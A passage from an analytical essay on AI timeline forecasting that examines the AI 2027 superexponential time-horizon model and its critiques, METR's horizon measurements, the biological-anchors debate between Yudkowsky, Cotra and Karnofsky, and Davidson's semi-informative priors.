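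The full model then adds about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than they release, and accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Leaving these adjustments out makes it easier to see the curve's effect.

### A curve that becomes infinite

Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T the first doubling time and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. If a is zero, growth is exponential and the horizon after time t is H₀ × 2^(t/T). Otherwise the first doubling takes T, the second (1 − a)T, the third (1 − a)²T, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

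t = T × (1 + (1 − a) + … + (1 − a)^(n−1)) = (T / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^n).

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − at/T) / ln(1 − a).

The horizon after n doublings is H₀ × 2^n, so

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a)).

When a is 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6, so the horizon becomes infinite when the expression in brackets falls to zero, at t = T/a. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months, in December 2028. The formula has no sensible value after that, and a computational physicist who blogs as titotal entered a date in 2030 and got a complex number.

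The starting horizon does not appear in T/a, so it has no effect on when the curve becomes infinite. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than one of 15 minutes, and closing that gap takes about 36 extra doublings. These delay an SC by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but they delay Lifland's ten-year threshold by only eight months on the curve that becomes infinite. A Reddit user tried a start of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation and found that the most likely date for an SC was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, as one would expect when about half the simulated futures use a curve that depends on the starting point.

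Lifland and his colleagues answered this in a late 2025 post, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They think the doubling time depends on the AI's level of ability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. By that rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be about 160 years behind one with a horizon of 15 minutes. This is a reasonable answer to the Reddit test, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on the doubling time at 15 minutes, because the time until the horizon becomes infinite is proportional to it. The forecasters' own 80% interval for that doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, gives dates from April 2027 to September 2032.

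### What happens to the disagreement about the threshold

Lifland and Jurkovic measured horizons in working time, with about 2,000 hours to a year. A ten-year horizon is therefore 20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes, and a 1.5-month horizon is 250 hours, or about ten doublings. The table shows how many months it takes to reach each threshold, starting from March 2025.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold | Difference | Infinite horizon |
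|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | 28 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 15 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 8 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 4 | 30 |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. This puts the dates more than two years apart on the exponential curve but only eight months apart on the 10% curve, so on the faster curve the disagreement about what an SC needs has little effect on the dates. Readers who are confident in that curve hardly have to think about the threshold, but others may take the similar dates as a sign that the forecast is solid, when they come mostly from an assumption that both forecasters share.

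The choice of curve also matters more for Lifland, whose threshold is higher. Switching from exponential growth to the 10% rule brings his date forward by three years and Jurkovic's by about sixteen months.

Yet the original model used exactly 10%, with no range, in every simulated future with faster growth. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland described the reasoning as "We'll just set it to 0.9, seems roughly reasonable". At 5%, his threshold would arrive 14 months later than at 10%. He added a range in May 2025, which moved the model's median by only a month. But a range on both sides of 10% mostly widens the forecast, and the median doesn't measure that spread.

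### Why doublings might get easier

The argument for the faster curve is based on an analogy with people. Someone who can carry out a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one-day to two-day tasks seems a bigger step. A working month is about 4.4 doublings longer than a working day, so under the 10% rule, going from one month to two should take 63% (0.9^4.4) as long as going from one day to two. Lifland and Jurkovic warned that the analogy might not apply to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

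titotal doubted it even for people. An amateur can get through a one-week programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job needs someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones, so for them the later doublings might be harder.

Lifland answers that long tasks mostly test the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI uses these skills repeatedly within a long project, so a small improvement helps at many points. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge, which an AI has to learn one at a time. This argument is plausible, and error correction in particular should help with almost any long task, but no particular number follows from it.

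titotal also asked what the curve implies near its end. It takes the horizon from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. The available chips, data and staff would barely change in that time, and this part of the model doesn't include AI's own help with research, so it is unclear what would cause the improvement. One could reply that nobody needs the curve beyond the SC threshold. But doublings already take only about 25 days by the time the horizon reaches Lifland's ten years, so the problem starts inside the range he used.

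He also argues that growth must at some point become faster than exponential, because he expects AI to someday be better than the best human coders at tasks of every length. An AI that succeeds at more than 80% of tasks at every length has an infinite 80% horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

*Timelines Forecast* had itself questioned this argument in a footnote. METR records whether an AI completes a task, not whether it does better than a person, so an AI could beat people at every length and still fail more often as tasks get longer. The later *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* tries to meet the problem with a thought experiment about human coders sped up a hundredfold. In the time that a task normally takes, they could make 100 attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

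1 − 0.98^100 = 87%,

which is above the 80% required, whatever the length of the task.

This is an intuition pump, and the assumption to test is that the attempts are independent. If a coder fails because of one missing idea, the next 99 attempts will probably fail for the same reason. The coder must also be able to recognize a successful attempt, which is easy when a program either runs or crashes but harder when the task is to design something people will want to use. Lifland said the exercise made him more confident in infinite horizons, but he did not treat it as proof.

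Even if horizons become infinite, the argument does not show when growth starts to speed up. The 10% rule starts at 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition, based on his coding experience, is that the effect becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He tested this by estimating how hard various doublings would be before looking at what his answers implied for the curve. The formula turned out to be too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept it because he found no better formula that was equally simple.

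In the meantime, he had changed the May 2025 version so that faster growth became more likely as horizons got longer, starting from a 25% chance. That made the median five months later. He later told AXRP that he now gives a 90% chance, up from 45%, that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, with a wide range for how much faster. He also said in that interview that the dependence on people's intuitions is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that most of them would extend the same way.

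### What the authors conceded

titotal published the critique in June 2025 and argued that the model was too weak for anyone to base decisions on. The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for corrections. It gave titotal $500, and another $500 to a second reviewer, Peter Johnson.

| Objection | Response |
|---|---|
| The code lets AI speed up research too much, too early | Accepted as a bug |
| The curve in a widely shared graph did not come from the model | Accepted, with an apology |
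| Shorter delays before release are not evidence for faster-than-exponential growth | Accepted, and the argument withdrawn |
| The "exponential" case is faster than exponential once AI helps with research | Wording changed, model kept |
| Faster-than-exponential growth has too much weight | Rejected: 45% was too low |
| Forecasters should not adjust fitted curves by intuition | Rejected |

titotal found the first problem by running the model backwards. It started with AI making research 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and ended with a factor of 8.5 at SC. When titotal extended this into the past, the factor for 2022 came out at about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing researchers down. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, so that halfway to SC the factor would be 1.87. The code interpolated the whole factor and got 3.06. Fixing this moved the median nine months later.

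The corrections, along with changes Johnson had prompted and a few of the authors' own, moved Lifland's median in the time horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors call this normal for a new field and point out that 30% is still a serious possibility. That is fair, but few readers of the April version would have guessed that debugging could move the median by more than two years.

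The graph caused a different confusion, because people used it to grade the forecast. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and a separate bug made the line steeper still in 2025. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. On LessWrong, tdko called this strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, because the line on the graph reached four hours by the end of that year. The formula with the model's central numbers gives about 33 minutes for August and a little over an hour for December, so GPT-5 was far behind the graph but only slightly behind the model.

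### Adjusting a fitted curve: the RE-Bench ceiling

The sharpest disagreement about intuition was over the second method, which used RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems. RE-Bench is scored so that METR's reference solutions get 1, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off, to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, which is better than about 95% of human attempts.

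The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about where it will level off, so AI 2027 assumed a ceiling of 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With that ceiling, the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data as well, the curve leveled off close to the scores AI had already achieved and never reached 1.5.

The authors replied, rightly, that accepting a ceiling of about 0.5 makes no sense when reference solutions already score 1. A forecaster who knows something that the data points don't reflect should use it, and ignoring that knowledge doesn't make a fit more objective.

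But ruling out a ceiling of 0.5 doesn't show that the ceiling is 2.0. The forecasters cite METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores, which average 1.67. They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year, but titotal pointed out that every ceiling they tried was well above 1.5, the score they were trying to date. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach that score. The test therefore showed that the date was stable within a range the forecasters had already chosen by judgement.

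Each forecaster entered his own range of dates into the simulation, which did not use the fitted date. The fit put the date between early 2026 and early 2027. Jurkovic's 80% interval ended in November 2026, but Lifland's ran to January 2031. titotal thought readers would assume that the curve had produced these ranges. The authors agreed that they should have explained this better, but they defended using their own ranges, saying that Lifland had thought the fit left out too much uncertainty.

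Widening the range was probably sensible, but the only reason Lifland gave next to the numbers was that three months had passed without a new record. That might justify a small delay, but not four extra years at the upper end. Readers could see the adjustment without knowing why it was so large. The successor model has no RE-Bench step.

### What METR's measurements can show

The data available in June 2025 were not enough to determine the shape of the curve. Two formulas that titotal fitted to METR's time horizons, each with three adjustable parameters, matched the measurements about equally well. One, the type of curve used in *AI 2027*, became infinite by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year.

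METR has since measured many more models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. By the time of Lifland's interview with AXRP, less than a year later, the latest figure was about 14 hours. The horizon had therefore doubled 2.6 times, taking at most about four and a half months per doubling on average. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports METR's revised long-run estimates of a doubling every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023. The estimate since 2023 is equal to 4.3 months, very close to the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen.

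Their judgement about speed has therefore held up well. The shape is harder to check, because the two curves start out almost identical:

| Date | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| September 2026 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| June 2027 | 16 hours | 104 hours |
| March 2028 | 64 hours | About 5 working years |

By September 2026, the curves differ by a factor of 1.8. An exponential curve with a doubling time of 3.7 months (about 113 days) would also reach seven hours by then, and that doubling time is within the 95% interval for METR's trend since 2023 (107 to 161 days). A forecaster who sees a seven-hour horizon therefore can't tell whether doubling times are getting shorter or were always a little shorter than 4.5 months.

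METR compared curve shapes in its original 2025 paper and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This result hardly counts against the *AI 2027* curve, even though that curve, like a hyperbola, becomes infinite at a fixed date. A standard hyperbola has an exponent of −1, while the *AI 2027* curve has an exponent of −6.6, which keeps it close to an exponential for much longer. A curve that slows down is also difficult to test, because it too can stay close to an exponential for a long time. METR sees no sign of slowing and warns that small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses METR's own data to argue for a competing hypothesis.

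The curves separate clearly only at horizons that METR struggles to measure. The revised task set that METR (2026) released in January already contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

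Errors in the task lengths are another problem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount would not change the shape of the curve, but one that grows with task length would. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and faster-than-exponential growth could look exponential. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. A more basic doubt is whether the standard method estimates the horizons correctly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's results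 for 228 tasks with a different statistical model, which predicts the AIs' successes better overall and gives different horizons.

Faster progress would not settle the matter either, because progress in the *AI 2027* model can accelerate for two reasons. Longer tasks may become easier to master, and AI may speed up the research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's November study of Anthropic attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration there to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. That supports the second reason and leaves little of the acceleration to the first. The study also relied on an index of benchmark scores, not on time horizons. Lifland expects such an index to rise steadily with effective compute, even if time horizons don't. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is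 clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate.

The answer may also depend on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that growth is already well into the faster-than-exponential stage for large, easily checked software projects, because an AI can keep finding and fixing its mistakes. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI and data from Google suggest the opposite, and the gap between them and the forecasts is widening. Both could be right. An SC has to do all the coding at an AI company, including the parts that no test can grade, so an infinite horizon on easily checked software would not be enough to show that the SC forecast was correct.

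## Whether the model or the intuition comes first

Lifland's range of dates for RE-Bench came from his own judgement, although it appeared beside a fitted curve. Critics suspect that this is common, and that forecasters adjust a model's inputs until it gives the date they already expected. If so, the model makes the forecast look more precise but adds no evidence for it.

### Yudkowsky's case against biological anchors

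*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) makes this charge against Cotra's report, mostly through imaginary conversations with past forecasters. One of them is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers had reached that speed by 2008, but human-level AI had not arrived.

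In Yudkowsky's view, when transformative AI arrives depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph only the first. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Someone who puts today's minimum at 200 and the smartest living people at 190 gets a date 15 years away. But the 200 is made up, so the date is worthless even if the law is true. Guessing the minimum in several ways and averaging the results doesn't help.

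Yudkowsky also thinks the anchors measure the wrong thing. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently. Karnofsky answered that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily with power use, had shown insect-like abilities at insect-like power levels, and had no better measure available. He thinks computation has a similar record. That record is a good reason to prefer computation to power, but it supports only a loose link between brains and AI.

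Yudkowsky makes the accusation of tuning after the Open Philanthropy character explains that the model halves the computation required every two to three years. He replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced the answer of thirty years. This alludes to Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050, which fits the rule.

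A single forecast of thirty years is weak evidence of anything. Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was 40 years away and that several people he knew had read the same report and settled on 15 years or less. A commenter who fitted a line to past forecasts found a poor match with Platt's law, although the fit improved without the forecasts for dates after 2100. But Karnofsky's defence also implies that the report does little to decide between 15 years and 40, if careful readers can come away with either.

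Yudkowsky's joke was about algorithmic progress, which later proved to be Cotra's largest error. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* includes a test that she could have run in 2020. If the computation needed for a given result halves every two to three years, algorithms improved about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with 2006 methods should have been able to match any AI of 2021 by using fifty times as much computation. In 2006, researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. Epoch AI's later estimate of 3x a year would imply a far larger gain over those 15 years, about 14 millionfold, although that estimate describes recent models and may not hold as far back as 2006.

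None of this shows that Cotra picked the number to get 2050. Her stated reasons for slowing the trend had nothing to do with the final date, and she expected some readers to adjust it the other way.

### Karnofsky's reply: a bound on the date

Karnofsky replied later that month that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. Training a brain-sized network by brute force is one route to TAI, and by the time a company can afford it, someone will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one. Cotra's date is therefore a soft upper bound, meaning TAI will probably arrive by about then and might come much sooner. The prospect of new methods, which Yudkowsky thought made the calculation irrelevant, only makes an earlier date more likely.

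The bound holds only if brute force would eventually work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and expected a brain-sized version of GPT-3 to level off not far above GPT-3's abilities. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design, with decades of improvements, was a strong contender. Events have favored Karnofsky's view. Alexander notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that scaling has mostly kept working and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning.

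*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes this. GPT-5 used only about two and a half times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The reply attributes much of the recent progress to letting models compute for longer before they answer, and presents this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. But an upper bound allows for the early discovery of a method that needs less computation, so such a discovery is evidence against 2050 as a best guess but not as an upper bound.

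Yudkowsky's disagreement with the 2050 forecast also rests on intuition. In his essay, the Open Philanthropy character asks how he can deny that 2050 is even a soft upper bound and also say that it is predictably too late. He concedes that the objection has some merit, and answers that the method reveals almost nothing about the date and that, separately, he thinks it will be earlier.

A forecaster who has only an upper bound still needs judgement to turn it into a forecast, because medians of 2030 and 2049 are both consistent with an upper bound of 2050. Cotra thought that routes needing less computation made her dates too late, but that other factors, such as obstacles other than computation, might make them too early. She weighed these informally and kept the model's output as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky's median was 2060, several years later than the date he called an upper bound.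 He explained that he tends to adjust toward later dates because the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts something so dramatic. That adjustment may be sensible, but it is based on intuition, and it more than cancelled the effect of treating the model's date as an upper bound.

### The exchange of December 2025

Four years later, Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, invited people to dispute his account of Open Philanthropy's history. He thought its staff had been earnest, but he said they hadn't recognized how hard it was to forecast timelines without being influenced by what pleased their funders and friends.

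Several replies count against this social version of the charge. Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise in which eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve for AGI without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra's report did. If she had been fitting her model to her friends' opinions, her date should have been earlier.

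Yudkowsky also suspected that superforecasters funded by Open Philanthropy had sensed that it wanted long timelines. Another commenter pointed out that two years after Cotra had predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025, the superforecasters predicted that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million. People trying to please Open Philanthropy were unlikely to disagree with its own report by so much, and Yudkowsky accepted that they might have been honest but wrong.

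The argument about method began when someone asked whether Yudkowsky valued Kokotajlo's work on short timelines, which Kokotajlo sees as building on Cotra's. Kokotajlo then said that when he changed each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought correct, he got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if biological anchoring could yield either 2030 or 2050, Kokotajlo would not "admit that the intuition comes first".

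Kokotajlo recalled that playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he said it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions. He said that intuitions still play a central role in his own work, and that a model helps him express them, refine them and sometimes change them. He promised to say so more prominently in future releases.

His account is believable, but nobody can check his memory of whether the model or the intuition came first. To find out, forecasters would have to choose their parameters without seeing the resulting dates. The order may also matter less than Yudkowsky's question implies, because Kokotajlo defended his most important change in public with the Compute Fairy. Readers can argue about whether 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough without knowing what date he had in mind when he started.

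### What a model's output is evidence for

People in these debates sometimes treat a model's output as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. At other times they use the model to check whether a belief fits known trends, or to show what an informed person thinks. A model can be useful for one of these purposes and poor for another.

A model's output is evidence about when transformative AI will arrive only to the extent that something other than the forecaster's expectations determines the inputs. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* compared Cotra's model to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy. Drake's original inputs gave anything from 1,000 to 100 million. Even though the multiplication is correct, the result is only as reliable as the guesses used as inputs. Cotra's model has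 a firmer basis because people had measured the price of computation, but its date still depends heavily on inputs that nobody had measured, such as the effective horizon length.

Kokotajlo once praised the model for assuming almost nothing. Someone who thinks data will be the bottleneck, for instance, can enter a trend for data instead. He compared the framework to a climate model and wanted everyone's timelines to start from some version of it. But a framework that can accommodate nearly any view can't favor one date over another. It is better for showing what else a person must believe to expect a given date.

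To see how this works, take 10²³ FLOP as the size of the largest training run in 2020 and let effective compute grow at a constant rate. The table shows the largest requirement, in FLOP with 2020 methods, that a company could meet by each date:

| Date | Growth of 3.6x a year | Growth of 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³³ |
| 2040 | 1 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10⁴³ |

At the slower rate, a person who expects TAI in 2030 must think that it needs about a millionth of Cotra's median requirement. At the faster rate, which is Epoch AI's figure, they can put the requirement at 2 × 10³³, less than two OOMs below her median. A person who expects TAI after 2040 must instead expect growth to slow down well before then, or think that TAI needs more computation than Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution, or think that something other than computation will delay it. Each of these beliefs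 is defensible, but someone with only a gut feeling about 2045 may never have noticed that they need one of them. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to this use of the model, because it doesn't matter where the date came from.

Kokotajlo's forecast of 2030 deserves some weight even without a model, because he had thought about the question for a long time. But readers may count his opinion twice. Suppose a reader is undecided about whether TAI will arrive by 2035 and thinks Kokotajlo would be three times as likely to predict it if it were true than if it were false. His forecast should raise the reader's probability from 50% to 75%. If the reader then treats the output of his model as a second, independent source of the same strength, the probability rises to 90%. When the model's inputs are mostly his own judgements, little of the extra 15 points is justified. Lifland's RE-Bench ranges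 made a similar mistake easy.

The AI Futures Project now lists "intuition informed by arguments" as one way to forecast AGI, alongside deferring to experts and extrapolating revenue, computation or benchmark scores. It also builds models because forecasters otherwise weigh all the considerations in their heads, where nobody else can see the weights or try different ones. This is a more modest claim than Kokotajlo's comparison with climate models. He had also argued against averaging Cotra's framework with other methods, but the group's final forecasts draw on several methods.

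Intuition is also a legitimate check on models. A model includes only some of what a forecaster knows, so a strong sense that the output is wrong may be the first sign of an omission or a bug, as it was when titotal ran the AI 2027 model backwards. A forecaster who overrides a result because of that sense should be able to say what the model got wrong. If their only objection is that the date looks too early or too late, Yudkowsky's suspicion is reasonable.

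### Whether the best available argument is good enough

Another defence of the biological anchors is that they are weak but still better than any other way of predicting timelines. A researcher who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety center that Open Philanthropy funded, made this case in the December 2025 comments. The researcher agreed that the argument behind the anchors was "kind of crazy" in an absolute sense. It assumes that the gap between what nature builds and what engineers build is about the same size in different fields, so that comparing eyes with cameras could be a guide to brains and AI. Open Philanthropy had checked this assumption on a few cases with known answers and found that it roughly worked, but the write-up was only eight pages long.

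A second commenter doubted that such an argument should change anyone's forecast much. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a reader gives TAI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. If a good argument for that date is four times as likely to turn up when the date is right, finding one raises the reader's probability to 50%. But people will produce crazy arguments for every date, whatever the truth. If a crazy argument is only 1.1 times as likely to turn up when the date is right, finding one raises the probability to less than 22%, even if it is the best argument anyone has found.

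The same commenter also made the point without Bayes' rule. When people have thought of only a few of the ways AI might develop, a new model adds one detailed possibility to several vague ones, and it may be improbable even if it is the clearest.

The researcher from CHAI accepted this reasoning but not its application to Cotra's report. They had used "crazy" to mean that the argument was hard to reconcile with the differences between how brains and computers work, and that little written evidence supported it. They still gave it a "medium" probability of being a generally good framework. They added that someone who starts with only vague opinions can reasonably change them a lot after hearing an argument with even a slight connection to reality.

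Their disagreement is about how much weight the framework deserves. If a reader would otherwise give TAI a 10% chance by 2050 and a model's estimate is 50%, putting 5% of the weight on the model raises the reader's probability to 12%, and putting 40% on it raises the probability to 26%. The researcher listed what would justify more weight, including a fixed rule for choosing what to compare, more cases, and a check that the gap between nature and engineering had looked similar across fields in 1950 or 2000. Nobody seems to have done this work, so the weight remains a judgement. In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review, Alexander gave the framework very little weight, saying only that his update was not "literally zero".

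Yudkowsky would rather forecasters say "I don't know" than use a method with false premises. In his 2021 essay, he also rejected the idea that people who doubt their own view should move toward Cotra's. A distribution for AGI with a median 50,000 years away is far more spread out than hers, but it gives about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which doesn't sound humble. Being uncertain is therefore not a reason to default to 2050 or any other date.

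But he had said more than "I don't know". A commenter pointed out that in 2017 he had bet, not entirely seriously, at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and that in 2022 he had joked that a newly conceived child might not live to reach kindergarten. The commenter argued, fairly, that he shouldn't get credit for avoiding a forecast while also implying one.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* says the underlying question is which methods produce arguments with any connection to reality. Its example is Fermi estimation, in which people multiply several rough guesses. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the result is typically off by a factor of four to five, which is often good enough. The method breaks down if one guess could be off by any amount. In Cotra's model, the plausible values for the effective horizon span about eight orders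 of magnitude.

A commenter on that reply had faced a similar choice in 2015, while writing a report on the future market for carbon fiber in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by more than three orders of magnitude, so the commenter persuaded their employer to publish a flowchart of what might happen and how to respond, instead of an estimate. This was clearly right for a market forecast, because nobody can plan for sales of between $10 million and $10 billion.

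Timelines are less sensitive to error, because effective compute grows so fast that an error of three orders of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by only three to five years. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec makes this defence, saying that even three orders of magnitude are only ten years of hardware progress. The real Moravec was wrong by more than that, because he estimated the compute needed to run a mind rather than to create one. In 1988 he had no way of knowing that AI would need a separate training phase that uses an enormous amount of compute.

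## Separating a starting belief from the evidence

Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's expectations had influenced her inputs, and nobody could check, because she had no record of what she believed before building the model. Bayes' rule lets forecasters write down a starting belief and the weight of new evidence as separate numbers. In its odds form, it is

odds after an observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

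The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 30% has odds of 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The starting odds and the likelihood ratio both usually involve judgement, but people can argue about each separately.

Suppose one person gives TAI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and another gives it 50%. Both think a new result was twice as probable if TAI will arrive by then as if it won't, so they move to 18% and 67%. They still disagree, but they know the disagreement comes from their starting beliefs rather than from the new result.

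A starting belief is hard to separate from the evidence because most people's view of TAI already reflects what they have read about AI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to construct a prior that leaves out nearly all of that evidence.

### Sixty-four years of failure

Davidson, then Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort is going into the field and that it has not yet produced AGI. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. He asked what probability of AGI by 2036 this person could reasonably assign in 2021.

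He treated each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The simplest way to estimate that chance is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If every possible chance from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start, the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures, that gives AGI a chance of 1/66 in the next year and about 20% over the next 16 years.

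But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in its first year and 91% in its first ten. People in 1956 already knew that ambitious research rarely succeeds that fast. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, f, that the forecaster chooses. If b = 1/f − 1, the chance that the next year fails after n failures is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). Multiplying these fractions for m years in a row cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m). The chance of success within m years is therefore

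m / (b + n + m).

If f is 1/300, b is 299, and the chance of AGI in the 16 years after 2020 is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

| First-trial probability | Years needed for a 50% chance, as seen in 1956 | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

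The 64 failures make little difference to anyone who expected AGI to be hard. If the yearly chance started at 1/1000, it falls only to 1/1064. The probability of 64 failures in a row is b / (b + 64), which is 94% for an f of 1/1000 and 61% for an f of 1/100. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore only about 1.5, so someone who initially gave them equal weight should now give the more sceptical one 61%. Davidson concludes that decades of failure can't justify a very low forecast. Anyone whose forecast is well below 5% must have expected, before the research began, that AGI would probably take centuries.

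The formula also contains a judgement about how fast to learn from failure, which Davidson settled by testing his intuition on an example. In it, someone thinks AGI has a 1/100 chance each year, and then 50 years pass without it. Davidson found that lowering the yearly chance to 1/600 would be much too large a change, and lowering it to 1/105 much too small. The formula above lowers it to 1/150. He also considered a faster rate of learning, which would lower it to 1/200. That rate reduces the 8.9% in the table to 6.4% and the 4.2% to 3.6%, so the rate of learning matters much less than the choice of f.

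### Choosing the first-trial probability

To choose f, Davidson looked at reference classes, which are groups of cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the one in question. He used four:

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability | Relevance, in his view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | Highest |
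| Technologies that transform work and society | Perhaps two such changes have ever happened | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Few of them are likely to arrive in any one decade | Below 1/100 or 1/300 | Weak |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About one in 170 unsolved conjectures falls each year | About 1/170 | Lowest |

The best data belong to the class Davidson considered least relevant. The most relevant class has a selection problem, because its eleven technologies all succeeded and a fair sample would include fields that failed. Partly to correct for this, he preferred 1/300 to 1/50, which he called optimistic. Using 1/50 would have given a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, almost three times the chance with 1/300, so his allowance for missing failures has a large effect on the result.

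Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice, and called all the arguments fairly weak. He had picked these classes because he could get usable numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant. Reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold cheaply, but he wasn't sure what numbers those would give.

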